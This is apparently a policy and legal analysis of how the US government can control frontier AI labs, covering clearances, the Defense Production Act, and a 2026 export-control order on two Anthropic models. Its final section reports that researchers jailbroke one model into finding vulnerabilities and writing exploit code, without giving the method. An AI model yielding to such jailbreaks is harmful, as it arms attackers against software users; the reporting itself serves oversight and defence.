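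If a foreign sovereign wealth fund bought control of an American AI lab and accepted a proxy agreement, it could block a merger, but the proxy holders would decide on training runs, releases and customers without consulting the fund. Hart and Moore described this separation of control from profit. Control passes to private citizens, and the state's power lies in approving them and being able to withdraw the clearance. A fund that held only a quarter of the shares would probably keep a director, who could discuss the lab's budget but not its classified work.

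### What a chief executive may not know

Running a cleared company doesn't entitle anyone to know everything it does. Access to intelligence sources and certain secret programs requires authorizations beyond a Top Secret clearance. Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, had a Top Secret clearance but lacked authorizations that roughly 400 others had, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, citing a December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report. SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking a higher clearance because officials would have asked about his foreign contacts and past drug use. The Daily Beast, citing the same newspaper, reported that he could not enter the classified facilities of Starshield, SpaceX's national security business, or learn some details of the spy satellites his rockets carried.

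Even the clearance Elon Musk already held required him to report foreign travel and personal matters to the Pentagon under "continuous vetting", according to *Elon Musk and SpaceX Face Federal Reviews After Violations of Security Reporting*. An AI executive who raises money abroad would face the same requirements.

The senior management official must stay "fully informed of the facility's classified operations", so at least one cleared person near the top has to know about them. But that person cannot share the details with uncleared directors. A lab could also put its classified work in a subsidiary, and the government may then exclude the parent company from classified information instead of clearing it, according to rules reprinted by CustomsMobile. The parent's board would then allocate money and computing power to work it could not examine.

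Even a company official with a security clearance may know very little about how a government uses the company's model on a classified network. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems through a 2024 deal with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and cloud. Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on such networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before March 2026, Claude was also the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so Amodei could hold every clearance and still learn only what officials or contractors chose to tell him.

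Secrecy serves a serious purpose here, because every extra person briefed on an operation could leak it. But a director doesn't need a list of targets to judge whether a lab should support a type of mission. In one compromise, a small committee of cleared directors, similar to the one in a special security agreement, would hear about categories of use and could object to them. The government would have to agree to this, because it decides who needs to know.

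### The Oppenheimer case

The state can end an expert's influence by withdrawing access to secrets. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons work after the war. In October 1949 his committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman approved the bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month.

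A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer used classified files that the defense could not see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority's reasons included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission agreed 4–1 on June 29, but it dropped the hydrogen bomb as a ground and relied on his Communist associations and "fundamental defects" in his character. The security case had some substance, because Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

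His consulting contract was due to expire the day after the commission voted, so the commission could have stopped using his advice by letting the contract lapse. Withdrawing his clearance also shut him out of secret work across the government and showed other scientists what could happen to them if they dissented.

In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. Her department had inherited the commission's nuclear weapons work. She found that the commission had violated its own rules, but she did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer had been a security risk.

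Contractors' employees who are denied a clearance or lose one can now usually get written reasons and a hearing. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have rarely questioned the security judgment itself. If an AI researcher loses her clearance after objecting to a military use of a model, her lab cannot keep her on the classified project, even if its managers think she was right.

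### What a lab can defend alone

The strongest reason for involving the state in frontier AI is that a hostile state may try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, identifies 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, from hacking to bribing staff. It also sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

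Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Level 3 should stop a criminal gang or an ordinary insider, in an attack that takes about ten professionals several months and costs up to $1 million. At level 4, the attacker is a leading cyber power running a standard operation with roughly 100 people, a year and $10 million. At level 5, the attacker is one of the most capable states, which makes the theft a top priority and commits perhaps 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion.

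A lab can make considerable progress on its own by keeping the weights on fewer machines, letting fewer employees reach them, limiting how fast data can leave, and hiring outsiders to attack its systems. But Nevo and colleagues judged level 5 unattainable at the time and thought that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. A company has no spies to learn what a foreign intelligence service is planning, and no police powers to investigate employees whom that service might be threatening.

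Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue for much deeper state involvement. They claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Their evidence comes largely from unnamed officials and researchers, and they redacted parts of the published text, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Some of it also concerns failings that a lab could fix without the state. For example, a former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone extract the company's model weights, and said the flaws went unaddressed for months after people reported them to security teams and management.

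Their more distinctive point is that labs have to protect more than model weights. Researchers they interviewed thought that a single insight about training could make it ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Securing servers cannot prevent that conversation, so they turn from protecting machines to vetting people.

### Vetting the people who build models

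Harris and Harris say a national project should check researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications continuously and inspect their personal phones and laptops. They think the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and ignores useful public data. They would let private firms run better checks and use an executive order to allow labs to hire and dismiss people based on the results. They accept that these measures would slow research.

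Clearance requirements would also affect a large part of the workforce. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it includes naturalized Americans, who can get clearances. The main exception to the rule that ordinarily bars noncitizens is a limited access authorization, which US national laboratories use for foreign specialists and which Harris and Harris would expand aggressively. Without that expansion, labs that required clearances for their most important work would lose many of the people who do it now. Managers would also have a reason to promote people who could get cleared over better researchers.

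So far, labs have not had to clear all their staff. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government argued that the company's foreign employees were a security risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that the company's personnel undergo government clearance vetting, AIChief reported. He added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared personnel to develop models for classified settings. Clearing only some staff protects the classified project fairly well but the rest of the lab much less, and a spy interested in general training methods might prefer to work outside that project. The government can also restrict many more people, as it did in June 2026 with an export-control order that banned foreign nationals' access.

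### Whether protection brings control

Some kinds of protection involve almost no control. On lab security, Harris and Harris first recommend that the government regularly warn labs about foreign threats and quickly declassify useful information. A lab that accepted such warnings would still decide what to train and whom to sell to. Anthropic's clearance is also evidence that protection does not require control. DCSA granted it while both of the company's usage restrictions were in force, so the officials who protect secrets evidently did not need to control the model's permitted uses.

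Vetting lets the state decide who may work on a model, and officials can use that power to remove somebody for reasons unrelated to espionage. The usual safeguards are to keep the vetting agency separate from the office that buys the model, to publish the criteria and to allow an appeal to an independent panel. These help, but they have limits. Oppenheimer had a hearing before a separate board, but the officials who wanted him out controlled much of what the board and his lawyers could see.

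Government control is harder to avoid at level 5. The measures that Nevo and colleagues describe for it nearly cut the weights off from outside networks, which is hard to combine with selling a model to millions of people online. Somebody has to decide when a model may move from the isolated system to one that customers can reach. If the state supplies the isolated system, it will probably want to make that decision, which would give it control over the release. A lab could try to keep the decision by agreeing with the government on which capabilities require isolation and who judges whether a model has them. It would need that agreement before moving the weights, because afterward the government could refuse to let them leave.

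## Compulsory orders: the Defense Production Act

A lab can avoid the Pentagon's contract terms and clearance rules by refusing to do business with it, but the Defense Production Act (DPA) limits that freedom. Under this 1950 law, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic but designated the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court has decided how much the government can require of an AI lab under the law.

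### A wartime law on short renewals

President Truman signed the Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the law originally also let the government requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. By 1951 officials were dividing the country's steel, copper and aluminum between weapons makers and civilian factories. Congress let four of the seven titles lapse in 1953 and kept Title I (priority orders and allocation), Title III (loans and purchases) and Title VII (general provisions).

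Later presidents used what remained of the act for many other purposes. The Associated Press, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), mentions gas and electricity for California, relief after Hurricane Maria and a shortage of baby formula. The legal definition of "national defense" covers such uses because it includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries. Five days earlier, the government had announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

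Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended them to September 30, 2026. Trump signed the latest extension on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). It is part of a stopgap spending law. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026.

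The Act was therefore in force on November 30, 2026, but was due to expire in less than two weeks. Another stopgap looked inevitable that day, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, but it would extend the Act only if Congress included the Act in it. The government would still have some powers if the Act lapsed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the first President Bush relied on other statutes to give military orders priority. Four sections of the Act also never expire, including those on liability protection and voluntary agreements.

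### Priority orders and allocation

Title I contains the compulsory powers. A rated order is a contract that a company must accept and perform before its ordinary work because the government considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Commerce Department's rules, which cover most industrial goods and services, have two ratings. DX orders, for programs of the highest national urgency, take priority over DO orders, which cover all other rated work. A company filling a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year, nearly all without dispute.

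The rules let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order.

Willfully disobeying an order can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, though its executives would take prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt.

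The best-known recent rated order came during the Covid pandemic. On March 27, 2020, Trump told his health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts. The resulting contract, signed in April, was for 30,000 ventilators for a total of $489.4 million, and GM delivered them by about the end of August. But GM had already been preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small company that designed them, so the order hardly forced an unwilling manufacturer.

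Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce's rules, officials can make a company reserve capacity for expected rated orders, direct it to take or avoid particular actions, or cap how much of an item somebody may use. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for civilian-market controls. An allocation order for AI chips could limit the size of a lab's next training run.

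### An order for computing time that is already sold

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips and has promised all of them to customers. Its largest customer is an AI lab that pays $2 per chip-hour under a long contract and is halfway through a training run. The Pentagon places a DO order for 30,000 chips for 90 days.

The company has 15 working days to answer, and it cannot refuse on the grounds that it has sold out. Earlier rated orders keep their place, but the Pentagon gets its 30,000 chips before any unrated customer. The rules don't specify whose chips the company should take. It could take all of them from the lab or spread the loss over hundreds of smaller customers, so a private company may decide whether a frontier model is delayed. The government could make that decision itself with an allocation order.

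The Pentagon's order comes to 64.8 million chip-hours (30,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days). The company can charge the Pentagon what a comparable customer with an unrated order would pay, say $3 per chip-hour for a rental this short. Suppose the company takes all the chips from the lab, and the lab stops paying for them and rents replacements elsewhere at $4 per chip-hour because the market is tight.

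| | Without the order | With the order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's revenue | $129.6 million | $194.4 million | +$64.8 million |
| Lab's computing cost | $129.6 million | $259.2 million | +$129.6 million |
| Pentagon's cost | $0 | $194.4 million | +$194.4 million |

The lab will have difficulty suing the cloud company to recover its $129.6 million. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas invoked this protection after delivering jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War, when officials were pressing the company, often informally, to put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and held that the protection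 could also cover delays caused by informal pressure. The cloud company would still have to show that the order caused its breach. If it also cut off customers whose chips the Pentagon didn't need, it would still owe them damages.

Suing the government would probably fail as well. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a company's entire 1918 output of steel plate, and a customer called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of it below the market price. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and owed Omnia nothing. A lab that had leased particular machines, rather than a quantity of computing, would have a better claim. In 1931 the Court sided with a paper mill that had lost its own right to draw water when the government commandeered a power company's output. Under an ordinary cloud contract, though, the lab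 would most likely bear the loss.

### Money, information and voluntary agreements

Under Title III, the government can offer companies money to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. It could, for example, promise to buy computing time from a highly secure data center before anyone builds it. No company has to accept, although a lab short of capital may find it hard to refuse. Projects above $50 million that rely on purchases or subsidies normally need an act of Congress, but the president can waive this requirement in an emergency, and Trump did so for several energy programs in April 2026. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal year 2027, compared with the at least $13.1 billion Congress had appropriated in total since fiscal year 2020.

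Title VII gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government sponsorship. Trump used this power in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over production bottlenecks, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. AI labs could use the same procedure to agree on common security standards, or perhaps to slow their training runs together, which might otherwise look like a cartel. The attorney general would first have to consult the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anticompetitive approach would work. Joining would be voluntary, so a lab that wanted to keep racing could stay out.

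Title VII also lets the president demand information from "any person" when he considers it necessary to administer the Act. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the government must usually keep what it learns confidential.

President Biden used this power in an executive order of October 30, 2023. It required companies to report on training runs that used more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about twelve days.

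The order would have given officials some of the information that real authority depends on, namely which labs were training what, but it didn't require anyone to get permission for a training run. Critics argued that Congress had meant the Act's information-gathering power for surveys of industrial capacity, not safety oversight. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it, and Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A future president could issue a similar order while the power remains in force, but would face the same untested legal objection.

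### What Hegseth threatened

The reports of Hegseth's threat describe different demands. Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* quotes a defense official as saying the Pentagon would use Anthropic's product "regardless of if they want to or not". That could mean anything from faster delivery to permission for every lawful use. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Hegseth wanted to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs", which suggests retraining.

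Which one he meant matters legally, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) stressed the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He thought the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe. The lack of precedent makes the outcome hard to predict, but it doesn't settle whether the statute allows such orders.

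### Delivering the existing model first

The government's case is strongest if it only wants Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers. Anthropic already sold Claude for military work, and Title I covers services as well as materials. The company could object that Congress wrote these terms with factories in mind, but this argument would probably fail because the Act's definition of services includes effort needed for the use of a "critical technology item".

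Priority over other customers would help the Pentagon if there were too few computers to serve everyone who wanted Claude. It would have done little for Hegseth, because Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the model and objected only to two uses. An order to hand over the weights would be more useful to the Pentagon but harder to justify, because Anthropic sells the use of its models and could argue that it does not supply copies of the weights.

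### Dropping the usage restrictions

Suppose instead that the rated order is for Claude on "all lawful uses" terms. The government can point out that the Act lets it require a company to accept an order as well as to hurry one. A company free to attach any conditions it liked could defeat most orders by writing terms the government would never accept. Hegseth told Amodei in their February meeting that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses its planes, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*.

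Anthropic would rely on the rule that a company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. The ban on discriminating against rated orders entitles the government to terms as good as other customers get, and those customers couldn't use Claude for these purposes either. Boeing's planes come without such restrictions because Boeing's regular terms of sale don't include them.

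The government could reply that Anthropic had already negotiated looser terms for the Pentagon, which makes it harder to call any of its terms regularly established. The exception also comes from the Commerce Department's rules, which the department could change. If it did, Anthropic would have to argue from the statute itself that a power to set the order of deliveries doesn't include a power to rewrite what the company sells. A court could plausibly decide either way. An order that singled out Anthropic after a public quarrel would also invite the retaliation claim that Judge Lin later accepted.

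A victory here would give the Pentagon permission but would leave Claude's trained-in refusals in place.

### Retraining the model

An order to train those refusals out of Claude would require the most from Anthropic and have the weakest basis in the Act. Anthropic would say it does not supply a version of Claude without them. The government could cite the GM contract, since GM had not made ventilators before either. But GM was willing and built a device Ventec had already designed, while Anthropic would have to design a product it thought nobody should have.

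It could also raise the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from compelling speech. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites expressing messages she disagreed with. To train a model, staff write descriptions of the values they want it to follow and examples of good answers, and they judge the answers it gives. A retraining order would make them write in favor of conduct they oppose.

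The government would reply that it is ordering a tool, that nobody would mistake the output of a classified military system for Anthropic's opinions, and that many ordinary regulations make companies change their software. Courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes while letting the government regulate what the code does. In 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI found another way in before the court ruled on the argument. The compelled-speech argument is more persuasive for a general-purpose model that writes essays and gives advice than for one that only sorts satellite images. It would do little to help Anthropic fight an order for faster delivery.

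### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. This usually affects how much the government pays, not whether it may take the property, so an owner typically hands the property over and sues for money afterward. If a lab receives the market price for a rated order, it has little left to claim.

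If every lab refused to sell unrestricted use, its price would be harder to determine. A court could use OpenAI's "all lawful purposes" contract as a comparison, although OpenAI kept its own safety software in place.

If the government took a lab's weights and gave them to another contractor, it might owe the lab far more than the price of a license. The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property in 1984, and a secret loses most of its value once rivals learn it. The lab might wait years for the money, by which time the model would be obsolete.

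### The steel seizure

If the Act did not authorize a demand, the president might claim the power anyway as commander in chief. Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power. The Act still had its requisition title then, but the government had not used it. The government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

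Courts now mostly follow the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. In his view, a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, weakest when he acts against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. An order to deliver Claude first would probably have Congress's authorization. If Hegseth had seized Anthropic's weights, the company could have pointed out that Congress gave the president a requisition power in 1950 and let it lapse in 1953. The lapse is better evidence of Congress's will than silence would be. It is weaker evidence against an order to provide a service, because Congress has renewed Title I for more than seventy years.

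One seizure power from the same era survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant if its operator refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. A data center might fit that description, but a lab's research office hardly does.

Congress may narrow Title I. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act through September 2031. Under the bill, the president could use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would probably be a mild constraint, since presidents declare national emergencies freely and leave dozens in effect. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against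 American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that support could endanger the Act, because Congress must keep renewing it.

### Staff who can leave

Even if Anthropic lost every argument in court, someone would still have to retrain Claude. Congress designed the Act to direct goods and industrial capacity and excluded employment contracts from the priority power, so the government cannot use a rated order to keep a researcher at her job. Except in a military draft, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would also be an obstacle to forcing her to work.

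GM could replace a worker who quit, and officials could count and test the ventilators. Far fewer people know how to change a frontier model's behavior without damaging its other abilities, and they could resign or stay and do the minimum. Officials could check that the new model no longer refuses a list of requests, but they would struggle to tell whether the team had done its best on everything else. A rated order is still a contract, and Hart and colleagues assumed that no contract can specify this kind of effort.

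It is unclear how much this protects a lab. Many employees would stay for salary and stock, and some would agree with the government, especially during a war. A government that obtained the weights could also hire contractors to remove the model's refusals, since that takes much less work than training a new model. It would still need the lab's researchers to train the next one.

The Act is much better suited to controlling computing power. An order for chips doesn't rely on researchers who could resign, cloud companies offer broadly similar chips, and the order would look to a judge much like the Pentagon's everyday orders. If the government took a lab's chips during a training run, the lab might be unable to finish its own model, even though it would not have to build anything for the Pentagon.

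## An export-control order that took two models offline

The government can make a company supply something under the Defense Production Act, or forbid it to under export-control law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models. The order covered only foreigners, but within hours no customer anywhere could use either model.

### From launch to recall and back

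Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night and left its older models running.

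The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

### A license requirement by letter

US export-control law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license to send particular items abroad. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. For example, a company that shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco is treated as having exported it to Canada. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals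 under this rule.

The bureau usually imposes such requirements through published rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says earlier letters mostly concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

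These letters get very little review. Nobody outside the government has a chance to comment beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licenses, so more of the government is involved in reviewing a license application than in deciding to require a license. The 2018 act also exempts the bureau's work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge an agency decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

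### Why a rule about foreigners worked as a recall

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Checking was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build a model into internal tools that pass along their employees' requests. If a New York bank has 2,000 analysts using such a tool and 50 of them are foreign nationals, every request reaches Anthropic under the bank's account. Anthropic must then either cut off the whole bank or rely on the bank to check each analyst's nationality.

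The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

On June 26, access stopped depending on nationality. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Ordinary subscribers, including Americans, still could not use Fable 5.

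Allies complained about the order. British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter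 cited that risk, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law didn't cover it.

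The government could respond that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train a model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

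Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters don't reliably block them. A control on the weights themselves would have the firmest legal basis, but it would hardly have affected Fable's users, who never receive the weights.

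He concluded that the order was at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The Harvard Law Review essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on whether using a model is an export. That gave Legion most of what it had sought in court.

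### Amazon's report and the Pentagon quarrel

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order was set off by Amazon researchers' discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that SiliconANGLE cites.

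David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post that the blog thezvi reproduced. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a company that had promoted Mythos as a dangerous cyber tool could hardly dismiss a flaw in its safeguards. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

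Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in these results. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

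But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also found a way past Fable's safeguards within hours. It reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic had said at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Some observers suspected that the order was another punishment for the Pentagon dispute. The evidence is circumstantial but not trivial. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Sacks and Michael had already attacked the company in public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Trump told an interviewer on June 19 that "we didn't like what they were doing"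 and that Anthropic had since responded responsibly (Burg, 2026, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*).

Sacks denied any connection. The complaint also came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, and the controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic was not the only lab under pressure. Axios reported that OpenAI's newest model had been through government reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable. In the supply-chain case, Judge Lin could point to angry statements by the officials who imposed the designation, but Hegseth did not impose the export-control order, and his comment came after it.

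Amazon's report most likely caused the order, and the earlier quarrel probably left officials less willing to take Anthropic's word that the flaw was harmless. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company's handling of the problem had created a lack of trust. This doesn't explain why rival models stayed online if they could do the same things. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter from two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick whether he had tested all models against one standard. It also asked who had done the technical evaluations, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

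### What Anthropic promised

News organizations saw Lutnick's June 30 letter and reported its terms. Both DW and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman describe commitments by Anthropic as the basis for lifting the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane counts three commitments. Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day as the letter.

| Subject | Anthropic's published commitment | Lutnick's letter, according to press and law-firm accounts |
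|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for testing | Proactively detect and address security risks |
| Later models | Give government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases |
| Malicious use | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns and share threat reports before publishing them | Inform the government of malicious activity |
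| Severity scale | Draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners | Not among the three commitments |
| Computing power | Provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | Not among the three commitments |

Anthropic's promise of early access is therefore confirmed, but it is less clear whether Lutnick made it a condition. The general wording about protocols could include it. This matters because, according to Thomas and colleagues, he reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Because the terms are so vague, Lutnick would largely decide what counted as a failure.

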